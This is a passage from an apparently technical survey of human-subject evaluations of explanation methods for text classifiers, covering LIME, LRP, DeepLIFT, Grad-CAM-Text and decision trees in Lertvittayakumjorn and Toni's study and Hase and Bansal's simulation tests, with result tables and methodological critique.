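| Grad-CAM-Text | No | Yes |
| Decision trees | No | Yes |

The seven methods other than the random baselines come from five algorithms. LIME used 5,000 altered copies of each text. LRP and DeepLIFT, which work backwards through the network, normally score single words. For the n-gram versions, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni considered every phrase of two, three or four words and added up the scores of its words. This favours longer phrases, because each additional word with a positive score raises the total.

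Two of the five algorithms, LRP and DeepLIFT, may be nearly equivalent. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that the variant of LRP in this study gives exactly the same scores as DeepLIFT's basic rule if three conditions hold: DeepLIFT uses a reference input of zero, each neuron's activation function turns zero into zero, and the network has no biases. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni meet the first two conditions but don't mention leaving out the biases, so the methods could still differ.

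The biases matter because they allow a network's output to level off. Without biases, doubling all the inputs to a network of this type doubles its output, so it could not have the ceiling that made DeepLIFT and LRP disagree about "great" and "superb" in the earlier example.

LRP and DeepLIFT hardly differed in the examples that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni published. Their appendix gives the top five fragments for four texts, with counter-evidence for two of them, which makes twelve pairs of lists. In eleven pairs, the two methods chose the same five fragments, though sometimes in a different order, and in the other they differed by one word. Four texts are a small sample, but similar scores for LRP and DeepLIFT should not count as two independent results.

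The methods also differ in how much text they reveal. LIME shows participants only three single words, while three n-grams can together contain up to twelve. In Task 2, where participants see nothing else, this difference could matter as much as the choice of algorithm. The n-gram baseline partly addresses the problem by showing how well people do with randomly chosen phrases of similar length. But LIME has no n-gram version and Grad-CAM-Text has no single-word version, so a comparison between them changes both the algorithm and the length of the fragments.

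### Grad-CAM-Text

Jacovi and colleagues had already proposed an explanation method for text CNNs that gives every filter a threshold and lists only the n-grams whose values exceed it. This method works only if a single linear layer follows the filters. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's network has an additional hidden layer, so they developed two methods that work with several layers.

One of the methods adapts Grad-CAM. In an image model, each filter in the last convolutional layer produces a coarse map of where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each map by how much the class score would rise, on average, if the values in the map rose slightly. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero.

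In a text CNN, max pooling has already reduced each filter's output to one value, so there is no map to average over. Grad-CAM-Text calculates the effect of filter k on class j as

E(j, k) = |max(∂FC(v)_j / ∂v_k, 0)| × v_k.

Here v_k is the filter's value and FC(v)_j is the score for class j that the final layers calculate from v. The derivative measures how quickly the score would change if v_k changed slightly. A filter therefore has a large effect if its phrase fits the pattern well and the class score is sensitive to the filter's value. A filter that lowers the class score has an effect of zero.

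The method then scores each word by adding up the effects of all filters whose phrase contains it. It scores each phrase by adding up its words' scores and selects the highest-scoring phrases that do not overlap. Suppose the network has only four filters and the class is "positive".

| Phrase the filter found | Value | Derivative | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "superb battery" | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
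| "great sound superb" | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "after a week" | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| "strap broke" | 1.8 | −0.5 | 0 |

"Superb" occurs in two of the phrases and gets 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0. "Battery" gets 0.6, and "great" and "sound" get 0.4 each. The total is 1.8 for "great sound superb" and 1.6 for "superb battery". The method selects "great sound superb", rejects "superb battery" because the two overlap, and then selects "after a week" with 0.3. It thus rejects the phrase found by the filter with the largest effect in favor of a longer one.

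To find counter-evidence, the method keeps only the negative derivatives. "Strap broke" then has an effect of 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9. This counts once for each of the two words, so the phrase's total is 1.8.

Grad-CAM adds up positive and negative contributions before discarding any, so they can cancel out. Grad-CAM-Text discards either the positive or the negative contributions first, so the same phrase can be both evidence and counter-evidence if some filters that respond to it favour the class and others oppose it. In an Amazon review in the appendix, "Hope this helps someone" is among the top five phrases for both evidence and counter-evidence. Participants saw only the top three, but a phrase that appears on both sides would be of little use to them.

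### Decision trees that imitate the classifier

The other new method builds on model extraction, which trains a simple model to copy a complicated one. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, used decision trees as the simple models. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, so people can follow how it reaches its answer. In one test, they trained a model to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months and deliberately included the time until the cancer returned, an input that gave away the answer. They extracted ten trees from versions of this model. All ten used that input, and six used it in their first question.

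Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's trees approximate only the last part of the CNN, from the 150 filter values to the predicted class. Each class has its own tree, which predicts whether the CNN will output that class. The trees are trained on texts with the CNN's predictions as labels. At each step, the standard CART algorithm selects the split that best separates the labels, according to the Gini index. This index is 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares, so it is 0.5 for an even mix of two classes and 0 for a group with only one. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni then used the validation texts to prune branches that fitted the training data too closely.

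Bastani and colleagues used plain CART as a baseline and beat it by generating many extra training points. Their datasets had at most 569 examples, and extra points are probably less important with 100,000 reviews.

To explain one prediction, the method follows the text's path through the tree of the predicted class. Suppose the tree for "positive" branches on whether a certain filter's value is above 0.25. For the speaker review, the value is 0.9 and comes from "superb battery", so the text takes the "above" branch and the method collects this phrase. The phrase counts as evidence if, across the training texts, the filter's values correlate most strongly with the score for "positive". If another branch leads to "strap broke", and its filter correlates most strongly with the score for "negative", that phrase is counter-evidence.

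The path determines how many phrases there are, so a participant may see fewer than three. The phrases may also overlap. For the abstract on algebra and artificial intelligence, the evidence was "Addition becomes idempotent and" and "becomes idempotent and multiplication", which together contain only five different words.

The trees copy the CNN imperfectly. For the better classifiers, they agreed with the CNN on about 85% of the reviews and reached an F1 score of 0.89 against its predictions on the abstracts. On roughly one review in seven, then, the tree predicted a different class from the CNN, so the phrases on its path explain a decision the CNN did not make. Such disagreements are probably more common among the uncertain texts of Task 3, where a small error in the copy is enough to change the prediction.

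### One review, five explanations

The methods can disagree sharply. In one review from the study, a customer writes that a kitchen tool is OK but too big, uncomfortable to hold and too hard at the tips. The classifier predicted "positive" with a probability of 0.514, which makes it a typical uncertain case. These were the top fragments of evidence for "positive":

| Method | Evidence for "positive" |
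|---|---|
| Grad-CAM-Text | "comfortably in my hand", "I wanted : These", ". The tips open" |
| Decision trees | "imagined . The tips" |
| LRP, n-grams | "are hard , not", "about 6" between", "not what I wanted" |
| LRP, words | "are", "not", "6" |
| LIME | "comfortably", "wanted", "helps" |

LRP lists "not what I wanted" as evidence for "positive", while Grad-CAM-Text ranks the same phrase first in its counter-evidence. Grad-CAM-Text's top evidence phrase is also misleading, because the customer had written that the handles did not fit comfortably.

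The true label of this review is "positive" because the customer gave it at least four stars, but most readers would probably say "negative". A participant in Task 3 who correctly worked out from the fragments that the customer was disappointed would lose a point. Star ratings don't always match the text, and mismatches are probably more common among reviews that a good classifier finds difficult or gets wrong, which make up a large part of the study.

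### Questions, answers and participants

Each task used 100 texts per collection, 50 with correct predictions and 50 with wrong ones. Each of the nine methods explained every text, which makes 900 questions per task for each collection, or 2,700 across the three tasks.

Three crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk answered each question about reviews, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni averaged their scores. The questions about abstracts required some knowledge of the subjects, so the two researchers recruited graduates and postgraduate students in computer science, mathematics, physics and engineering to answer them, with one person per question.

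| | Reviews | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Answers per question | 3 | 1 |
| Answers | 8,100 | 2,700 |
| Participants | 367 | 121 |

The 488 participants gave 10,800 answers in total, about 22 per person in both groups. Nguyen collected more answers, but for a single task and fewer methods.

For the abstracts, each method has only 100 answers in each task. If confident right and confident wrong answers were equally common, the average of 100 answers would have a 95% margin of error of about ±0.2. For the 50 texts with correct predictions, or the 50 with wrong ones, it would be almost ±0.3. The margins for the reviews are smaller because each question has three answers, but the extra answers help less if workers who see the same fragments tend to make the same mistakes. Only one student answered each question about an abstract, so nobody can check whether a second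 student would have agreed.

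## What the three-task study found

In Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's study, only Task 2 showed clear differences between the explanation methods. Participants in that task guessed the classifier's prediction from three fragments of a text, and they did best with LIME's fragments on both reviews and abstracts. In Task 1, participants picked the more reasonable of two classifiers, and in Task 3 they decided uncertain cases. Most average scores in these two tasks were close to zero, on a scale from −1 (every answer wrong and confident) to 1 (every answer correct and confident).

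| Method | Task 1, reviews | Task 1, abstracts | Task 2, reviews | Task 2, abstracts | Task 3, reviews | Task 3, abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Random n-grams | 0.02 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| LIME | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| LRP, words | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.26 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| LRP, n-grams | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
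| DeepLIFT, words | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.26 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| DeepLIFT, n-grams | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Decision trees | −0.05 | −0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.10 | −0.11 |

### Task 1: telling two classifiers apart

On the reviews, Grad-CAM-Text had the highest score in Task 1, but it did not significantly outperform any other method, including the random baselines. The three workers who answered each question agreed barely more than expected by chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.05 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

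Because the workers agreed so little, the 300 answers per method are nearly independent. The margin of error is therefore at most about ±0.11, and no method is likely to have a true score above 0.2. More participants would probably not have changed the result.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni conclude that existing explanation methods cannot clearly reveal an undertrained network's irrational behaviour to lay people. However, the network may have had little irrational behaviour to reveal, because it still classified about four in five reviews correctly.

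The results on the abstracts were more encouraging, but only when both classifiers were right. In those cases n-gram LRP scored 0.24 and n-gram DeepLIFT 0.22, while LIME scored 0.02 and the decision trees −0.22. When both classifiers were wrong, no method scored above 0.03. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni conclude that the two n-gram methods can help people identify the worse classifier "to some extent".

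The evidence for this is weak. Each of these scores comes from 50 answers, so the margin of error could be as large as ±0.28. LRP and DeepLIFT choose such similar fragments that neither result confirms the other. Random n-grams scored −0.16, 0.40 below n-gram LRP, but chance alone could produce a gap of up to 0.39.

Participants also responded to features of the explanations that had little to do with the classifiers. When two explanations were about equally sensible, participants preferred the one with more fragments, in line with earlier psychological research on everyday explanations. This probably hurt the decision trees, because the better classifier's tree usually used only a few highly relevant phrases, which made the worse classifier look more reasonable. Showing the same number of fragments for both classifiers would have prevented this. Some participants also said they marked down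 oddly placed highlights, such as one in the passage "greedy algorithm. In this paper, we".

### Does a better classifier have better reasons?

Task 1 assumes that the more accurate classifier relies on more reasonable evidence. Two later studies of image classifiers also ask participants to pick the best model from its explanations, but their researchers did not simply make this assumption. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023) defines a more reasonable explanation as one that focuses more on features unique to the predicted class and less on irrelevant ones. For *Conversational Explanations* (2025), the researchers deliberately chose images for which accurate models gave more reasonable explanations, so anyone who understood the explanations could easily pick the best of three models.

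That selection would be unnecessary if accurate models always based their predictions on better reasons. It also makes the task measure how well participants understand explanations rather than how good the explanations are. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni do not describe such a selection. A score near zero in their study could therefore come from poor explanations, from participants who misread good ones, or from texts where the better classifier's predictions had no better basis.

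González and colleagues object that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, like Ribeiro and colleagues before them, made a single comparison between a model that clearly departs from human intuition and one that agrees with it. To find out whether the choice of models matters, they showed 48 crowdworkers highlights from two question-answering models side by side and asked which model would perform better. They paired a good model with either one trained to follow an absurd rule or a smaller, mediocre version of the good model.

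| Comparison | Correct with plain gradients | Correct with integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Good model and rule-following model | 89% | 95% |
| Good model and mediocre model | 85% | 52% |

The mediocre model was about 20 F1 points worse than the good one, yet people who saw integrated gradients did no better than chance at telling the two apart. Half of their comments said the highlighted words were irrelevant, compared with about 15% for plain gradients. González and colleagues leave open whether integrated gradients were more faithful, in which case an engineer might make better use of them.

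González and colleagues' experiment shows that the ranking of explanation methods can depend on the pair of models. But their description fits the LIME experiment better than the 2019 study, in which Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni made two comparisons, one for each collection of texts, and neither was easy. If the undertrained review classifier had clearly departed from human intuition, participants would have scored well above zero. The result on the reviews supports González and colleagues' main point that people struggle when both models look roughly sensible.

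The high success rates with plain gradients probably don't apply to text classification, because highlights in question answering can show directly that a model has picked the wrong answer, whereas Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's two classifiers always agreed on the predicted class.

### Task 2: guessing the prediction

Task 2 results differ sharply depending on whether the classifier was right. An answer counts as correct if it matches the classifier's prediction, even when that prediction is wrong.

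| Method | Reviews, classifier right | Reviews, classifier wrong | Abstracts, classifier right | Abstracts, classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Random n-grams | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| LIME | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| LRP, words | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| LRP, n-grams | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| DeepLIFT, words | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
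| DeepLIFT, n-grams | 0.47 | −0.01 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.32 |

Grad-CAM-Text and the decision trees were significantly behind LIME on the abstracts but not on the reviews. The gap on the abstracts came mainly from cases where the classifier was wrong.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni think LIME succeeded because it removes words to find the ones the predicted class depends on. Grad-CAM-Text and the decision trees also search for evidence specific to the predicted class.

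LRP and DeepLIFT gave acceptable evidence only when the classifier was right. In one review in the appendix, a customer complains that the songs listed for a hip-hop CD are not on it. The classifier predicted "negative", which counts as a mistake because the customer had given a high rating. LIME's top three words were "not", "bought" and "3", while LRP's were "it", "bought" and a full stop. A participant could guess "negative" from LIME's "not" but would learn almost nothing from LRP's list.

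Other researchers had already noticed the same weakness in image classifiers. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) reports that LRP's explanations are not class-discriminative. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023), a thesis that includes this work, adds that the heatmaps depend on the image but not on the class they are meant to explain. The proposed remedy, a contrastive version of LRP, compares the relevance for a class with that for an opposing concept.

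This would account for the pattern in Task 2. When the classifier is right, most of the striking words in a text belong to the predicted class, so a method can do fairly well by picking them out without separating the classes. When the classifier is wrong, words picked this way may well point to another class.

Longer fragments helped too, even when they were random. On the abstracts, random n-grams scored 0.29, slightly more than LRP and DeepLIFT did with single words. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni therefore recommend showing LRP's and DeepLIFT's words in context. Much of the benefit comes from showing more text, though the advice is still sensible. On the abstracts, LRP's lead over random selection was 0.19 with single words and only 0.15 with n-grams. LIME showed only three single words, yet it beat random words by 0.63 on both collections.

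### Persuasive words and the words the classifier used

A high score in Task 2 does not show that the classifier relied on the selected words. A program could take the predicted class and list the words in the text that are most typical of that class in the training data. If the prediction for the speaker review is "positive", the program would list "great" and "superb" without examining the network, and participants would easily guess the class. Wrong predictions would not reveal the problem either, because the program always picks words that fit the predicted class.

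Treviso and Martins came close to building such a program with their trained explainer. They showed people the words it chose, in shuffled order and without the text. For film reviews, people correctly guessed the model's prediction 96.75% of the time from an average of 2.7 words. They were right 89.25% of the time with five words from a method that repeatedly erases important words, and 73.5% of the time with five words ranked by gradient times input, a calculation closely related to LRP.

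The trained explainer was not necessarily unfaithful, because its training also encouraged it to reproduce the classifier's internal state. Still, its results on another task, judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, suggest that an explainer can communicate predictions well while explaining them poorly. The simple model trained alongside the explainer recovered the classifier's prediction 93.5% of the time. People recovered it only 58% of the time, the worst result of any method, apparently because the training had produced a code that they couldn't read.

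LIME's large advantage in Task 2 also depends on hiding the text. *Evaluating self-attention interpretability through human-grounded experimental protocol* (Bhan, Achache and colleagues, 2023) asked 100 employees of a consulting firm to classify complete texts with some words shaded in blue. Each person classified 100 texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. Some of the shading came from LIME and some was random.

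| Task | Accuracy with LIME | Accuracy with random shading |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film review | 96.4% | 95.2% |
| Horror or comedy | 79.1% | 79.9% |
| Action or drama | 84.9% | 83.0% |

LIME's shading made almost no difference to accuracy and saved people about one second per text at most. Bhan and colleagues asked people for the texts' true classes, so their experiment doesn't measure how well people can predict a classifier's mistakes. But it suggests that the words LIME selects are much less useful to someone who can read the rest of the text.

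### Task 3: deciding uncertain cases

In Task 3, participants had to work out the true class of a text they could not see.

| Method | Reviews, classifier right | Reviews, classifier wrong | Abstracts, classifier right | Abstracts, classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.53 | −0.43 | 0.32 | −0.30 |
| Random n-grams | 0.54 | −0.55 | 0.29 | −0.25 |
| LIME | 0.50 | −0.45 | 0.31 | −0.34 |
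| LRP, words | 0.50 | −0.54 | 0.33 | −0.44 |
| LRP, n-grams | 0.60 | −0.43 | 0.60 | −0.26 |
| DeepLIFT, words | 0.47 | −0.53 | 0.28 | −0.44 |
| DeepLIFT, n-grams | 0.59 | −0.49 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.51 | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.45 |
| Decision trees | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.29 | −0.50 |

Every method scored well when the classifier was right and badly when it was wrong, which is what we would expect if participants mostly followed the classifier. For the reviews, which have two classes, a little algebra shows how much they did so. Suppose that all answers are confident, and that participants accept a share a of the right predictions and a share b of the wrong ones. Their average score is then

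- a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1 on the right predictions,
- (1 − b) − b = 1 − 2b on the wrong predictions,
- a − b overall, because half of the predictions are right and half are wrong.

The overall score therefore measures only how much more often people accept right predictions than wrong ones, and anyone who always follows the classifier scores zero. The scores correspond to accepting about 77% of right predictions and 72% of wrong ones with random words, and about 80% and 72% with n-gram LRP. These estimates are rough because unsure answers count for half, but they show that the fragments did little to help people decide when to trust the classifier.

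Workers agreed with each other much more than in Task 1, with a kappa of 0.50 when confidence is left out. But workers who all follow the displayed prediction will also agree, so the higher agreement doesn't show that the explanations were clear.

N-gram LRP was the most consistent method in Task 3, coming second on the reviews and first on the abstracts. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni think that its evidence for wrong predictions is usually unconvincing, so participants pay attention to the counter-evidence, which often belongs to the true class. If so, n-gram LRP should do especially well when the classifier is wrong. But on the wrongly classified abstracts it scored −0.26, about the same as random n-grams (−0.25), so its whole advantage over them came from the abstracts the classifier got right. Its overall score of 0.17 is also within the worst-case margin of error of about ±0.2.

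The decision trees scored highest on the reviews and lowest on the abstracts. They supplied only about two phrases per explanation. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that this may be too little for choosing among three academic fields, which resemble each other more than positive and negative reviews do.

The study had no group that saw only the predicted class and the probabilities, so we cannot tell whether random fragments, the nearest substitute, helped or distracted people. *Explanations are a Means to an End* recommends testing a sample of people without explanations before the main study, so that researchers can choose explanations that add to what people already know.

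### The computer-science abstract

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni illustrate LRP's success in Task 3 with a computer science abstract. The classifier assigned a probability of 0.48 to physics and only 0.07 to computer science, which leaves 0.45 for mathematics. N-gram LRP selected "armed bandit settings with", "the Wasserstein distance" and "derive policy gradients" as evidence for physics.

A multi-armed bandit is a problem in which a program repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. Policy gradients are a technique for training programs by trial and error. The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are. All three are common in machine learning. The participant recognised the field and confidently chose computer science, which earned LRP a full point.

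LRP had marked these phrases as evidence for physics, so the participant succeeded by disregarding the explanation's main claim. The phrases usefully summarized a hidden text but did not make clear why the network preferred physics.

In Task 2, the same phrases would have cost LRP a point. The correct answer there would have been "physics", because the classifier predicted it, and the participant would have answered "computer science". (The abstract could not actually have appeared in Task 2, which used only confident predictions.)

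### How LIME's rank changes

LIME's rank depended on the task, so a developer who ran only Task 2 would have chosen it even for purposes where other methods did better. It ranked first of the nine methods on both collections in Task 2. In Task 1 it came seventh on the reviews and fourth on the abstracts, and in Task 3 it came sixth on both, behind random words.

LIME's large advantage disappears in Tasks 1 and 3, but the scores there are so close together that most of these changes in rank do not prove another method is better. The best evidence for a real reversal comes from the correctly classified abstracts in Task 3, where n-gram LRP scored significantly higher than LIME (0.60 versus 0.31).

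Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that LIME did poorly in Task 3 because it is good at finding both evidence and counter-evidence, so participants see convincing words for several classes, without context, and cannot decide. In the kitchen tool review, for example, LIME's counter-evidence was "not", "else" and "someone". The word "not" could negate almost anything, including "comfortably", LIME's top evidence word.

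This explanation is plausible, but an average score cannot confirm it because it combines accuracy with confidence. In *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI* (2024), participants guessed a model's predictions with and without explanations, and their confidence did not follow the same pattern as their accuracy. Reporting the two separately would better test whether LIME leaves people undecided.

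Grad-CAM-Text was the most consistent method, ranking joint fifth or better in every column of the first table. That makes it a reasonable choice for someone who needs one method for all three purposes with this type of network, although it clearly outperformed random fragments only in Task 2.

### How far the results apply to newer models

The classifiers in the study are very small by current standards. The review classifier has only about 113,000 trained values, not counting the ready-made word lists. Grad-CAM-Text and the decision trees both depend on the classifier's filter values, so researchers would have to redesign both methods for a modern language model. LIME would still work. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni call for tests on more advanced architectures.

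Even these small networks were hard to summarise. The decision trees for the better review classifier had more than 5,500 nodes each, while those for the better abstract classifier had between 325 and 565. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni think this suggests that the review task is more complex. However, the trees for the undertrained review classifier had about 6,400 nodes and copied it less accurately, so a large tree may mean only that a network's decisions are hard to copy.

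The weaknesses of the tasks depend less on the type of network. People will probably still prefer longer explanations and follow displayed predictions, whatever model produces them. *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (2022), a later study of simpler classifiers that match word patterns, separates two questions that the 2019 tasks partly mix. One experiment measures how well explanations agree with human reasoning, and another measures how well they teach and support people in a new task. Lertvittayakumjorn reports in the thesis that the new explanations did well on both.

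Language models can also explain a prediction in sentences. Participants in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* found these explanations easier to follow than highlighted words, which seemed fragmented and arbitrary to them. This result concerns preference, so the written explanations could still be less faithful.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment that resembles Task 3, except that participants could open the documents the AI system had used. The 208 crowdworkers received the system's advice along with an explanation of its verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty, or only a number for the uncertainty. People who said they relied heavily on the system tended to use its explanations, while those who relied on it less tended to consult the documents. Task 3 could not have revealed this difference,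 because its participants had no text to consult.

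## Predicting a model with and without explanations

Everyone in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's study saw either real or random fragments, so the results rank explanation methods but do not show how well people would have done without any explanation. Hase and Bansal measured this baseline by having the same people predict a model's output before and after seeing explanations. They ran separate tests for forward and counterfactual simulation. As far as they knew, nobody had run a counterfactual simulation test on a machine-learning model before.

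### The two tests

The forward test has four phases.

1. Participants study 16 examples, each with its correct label and the model's prediction but no explanation.
2. They predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, depending on how much time they have. They cannot look back at the examples.
3. They study the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predict the output for the inputs from phase 2 again, still without explanations of those inputs.

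The counterfactual test has two rounds. In both, participants see an input, its correct label, the model's prediction and an edited version of the input, then predict the model's output for the edited version. In the second round, they also see an explanation of the original prediction.

In both tests, the score of an explanation method is the change in accuracy from the earlier predictions to the later ones.

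### Four controls

In Nguyen's study and two others, participants predicted the output for the same inputs that the explanations described, so an explanation could reveal the answer. Hase and Bansal's version of LIME includes the predicted probability, so participants would only have to read it. The forward test therefore uses separate inputs for explanation and prediction. In the counterfactual test, the explanation stays visible, but it describes the original input, whose prediction participants already know. Baer and colleagues later addressed the same problem with heatmaps that did not reveal the class.

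The early predictions, made without explanations, serve as a baseline. People can learn a good deal about a model from examples of its behaviour alone, and Hase and Bansal write that no earlier simulation study had measured how much. Without this baseline, researchers may attribute to an explanation what participants learned from the examples.

The third control balances right and wrong predictions. One of the two models, a film-review classifier, was right 81% of the time, so a participant who ignored the model and correctly labelled every review in a random sample would score 81%. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of right and wrong predictions for each class, which cut that score to 50%. In the counterfactual test, the edit changed the prediction half of the time, so always answering "no change" would also score 50%.

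Finally, participants had to answer every question. Letting them skip questions would favour explanations that apply to very few inputs. Suppose a rule covers 10 of 100 inputs and participants get 9 of those 10 right. Their accuracy is 90% if they skip the rest, but about 54% if they have to guess the other 90 and get about 45 right.

### Five kinds of explanation

Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on both single sentences from film reviews and a table of personal records. From each record, the model predicts whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year.

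- LIME lists five words or attributes with their weights, along with a baseline value and the total.
- Anchor gives a rule under which the prediction will very probably stay the same. For the speaker review, the rule might be that the text contains "superb".
- Prototype compares the input with typical examples that the model has learned, and shows the most similar one and up to six features that matter for the resemblance.
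- Decision Boundary generates 10,000 variants of the input and picks the one with the fewest edits that gets the opposite prediction. It then shows up to four steps on the way there, with the model's score at each.
- Composite combines the other four.

Prototype is itself a classifier, whereas the other methods explain an existing model. It is a neural network that turns each input x into a point g(x) and gives class c the score max exp(−‖g(x) − p‖²), where the maximum is over all prototypes p of that class. It therefore predicts the class of the nearest prototype. A developer who wants these explanations has to replace the original classifier, but doing so lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points on both datasets.

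Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates in person, all of whom had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They excluded two who failed a screening test and one who finished implausibly fast. Ten came back to try another method on the other dataset. This gave 39 tests with 2,166 responses, about four tests for each combination of method and dataset.

### Gains in accuracy

The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% margins of error. Every response counts twice, once by type of data and once by type of test.

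| | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 11.25 ± 8.8 | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | 9.53 ± 8.6 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
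| Composite | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes are statistically significant: LIME's gain on the income records (p = 0.014) and Prototype's gain in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). Even these are doubtful. If no method had any effect, we would expect one of 20 comparisons to have a p-value below 0.05, and if the comparisons were independent, two or more would do so about a quarter of the time. A standard correction for 20 comparisons requires a p-value below 0.0025, and both results are above that.

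The Composite results add to the doubt about LIME. Composite includes LIME's explanation, yet it raised accuracy on the income records by only 0.3 points. The extra material may have distracted people from the useful part, or LIME's 11-point gain may be partly due to chance. With so few participants, the gap between the two methods is within the margin of error.

The study does not show that the explanations were useless, either. Eighteen of the 20 intervals include zero, but 18 also include a gain of ten points. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that some of the other methods may work and that their estimates are too imprecise to tell.

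Averaged over all five methods, accuracy did not change in the forward test but rose by about six points in the counterfactual test. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, reasoning that nothing else differed between the rounds. But participants were also answering the same questions a second time, and nobody repeated the test without explanations, so some of the six points could come from thinking again. Prototype improved by only about three points more than the average. Hase and Bansal suggest that its explanations may help only when people can see them next to the input. Some participants also said they had trouble remembering what they had learned when it was time to make predictions, which may have lowered accuracy for every method in the forward test.

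### Two edited reviews

Hase and Bansal discuss individual cases that show why some explanations help with edited inputs and others don't. The model classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. A program then replaced some words with others used in similar ways, producing "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". The edit kept LIME's main positive words, "funny" and "moment", and replaced its main negative word, "sucks", with the similar "bothers". A participant could infer from this that the prediction would stay positive, and it did. Of the six participants who saw LIME or Prototype explanations for this review, three were right before seeing them and five were right afterwards.

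Another positive review described a "bittersweet film" that was "rich with human events". The program changed this to a "teary film" that was "vibrant with devoid events", and the prediction became negative. Only 7 of 13 participants predicted this correctly with explanations, and no method improved on the first round. Anchor's rule was that "bittersweet" made a positive prediction very likely, which didn't help participants once that word was removed. LIME gave tiny weights to the words that had changed, so none of the edits looked important. Hase and Bansal conclude that better methods would have to distinguish features that are sufficient for a prediction from those that are necessary. In the speaker review, "great" and "superb" may each be sufficient for "positive", in which case neither is necessary.

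The second example also shows a weakness of the test. No reviewer would write "vibrant with devoid events", so participants had to predict how the model handles near-nonsense. Hase and Bansal defend using such inputs because they want to assess all of the model's behaviour, including how it treats text like this. Predictions about realistic reviews probably matter more to a developer.

### Ratings and correct answers

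Participants also rated explanations from 1 to 7 in answer to the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" LIME and Composite had the highest average ratings on both datasets. Prototype had the lowest on the income records.

Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people who rated an explanation highly were more likely to predict the output for the edited input correctly. The 95% interval for the effect on accuracy of moving from a rating of 4 to a rating of 5 was −2.9 to 5.2 percentage points for the film reviews and −2.6 to 5.3 for the income records.

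They say they have not ruled out a connection between ratings and accuracy. At the upper end of those intervals, a three-point difference in ratings would go with a difference of about 15 points in accuracy, which would be substantial. Still, anyone who chooses between methods by asking people for ratings is assuming a connection that this study tested for and did not find.

### Learning from heatmaps

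Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, criticise Hase and Bansal for always testing people first without explanations and then with them, since what people learn during the test could bias the results. They also object to showing the correct labels during training, because these are no use for predicting a model and can mislead participants. In their own study of image classifiers, each participant worked under only one condition and never saw the correct labels.

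In each of three rounds, participants studied five training images with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for seven new ones. Some saw a heatmap with each training image, but nobody saw heatmaps during the tests. To reduce the strain on memory, participants could look back at the training images while they answered.

Colin and colleagues compared six attribution methods with two controls. One control group saw no heatmaps, and the other saw maps of whatever stands out visually in a picture, which do not depend on the classifier. If those maps had helped, the benefit of real heatmaps might have come only from people paying closer attention.

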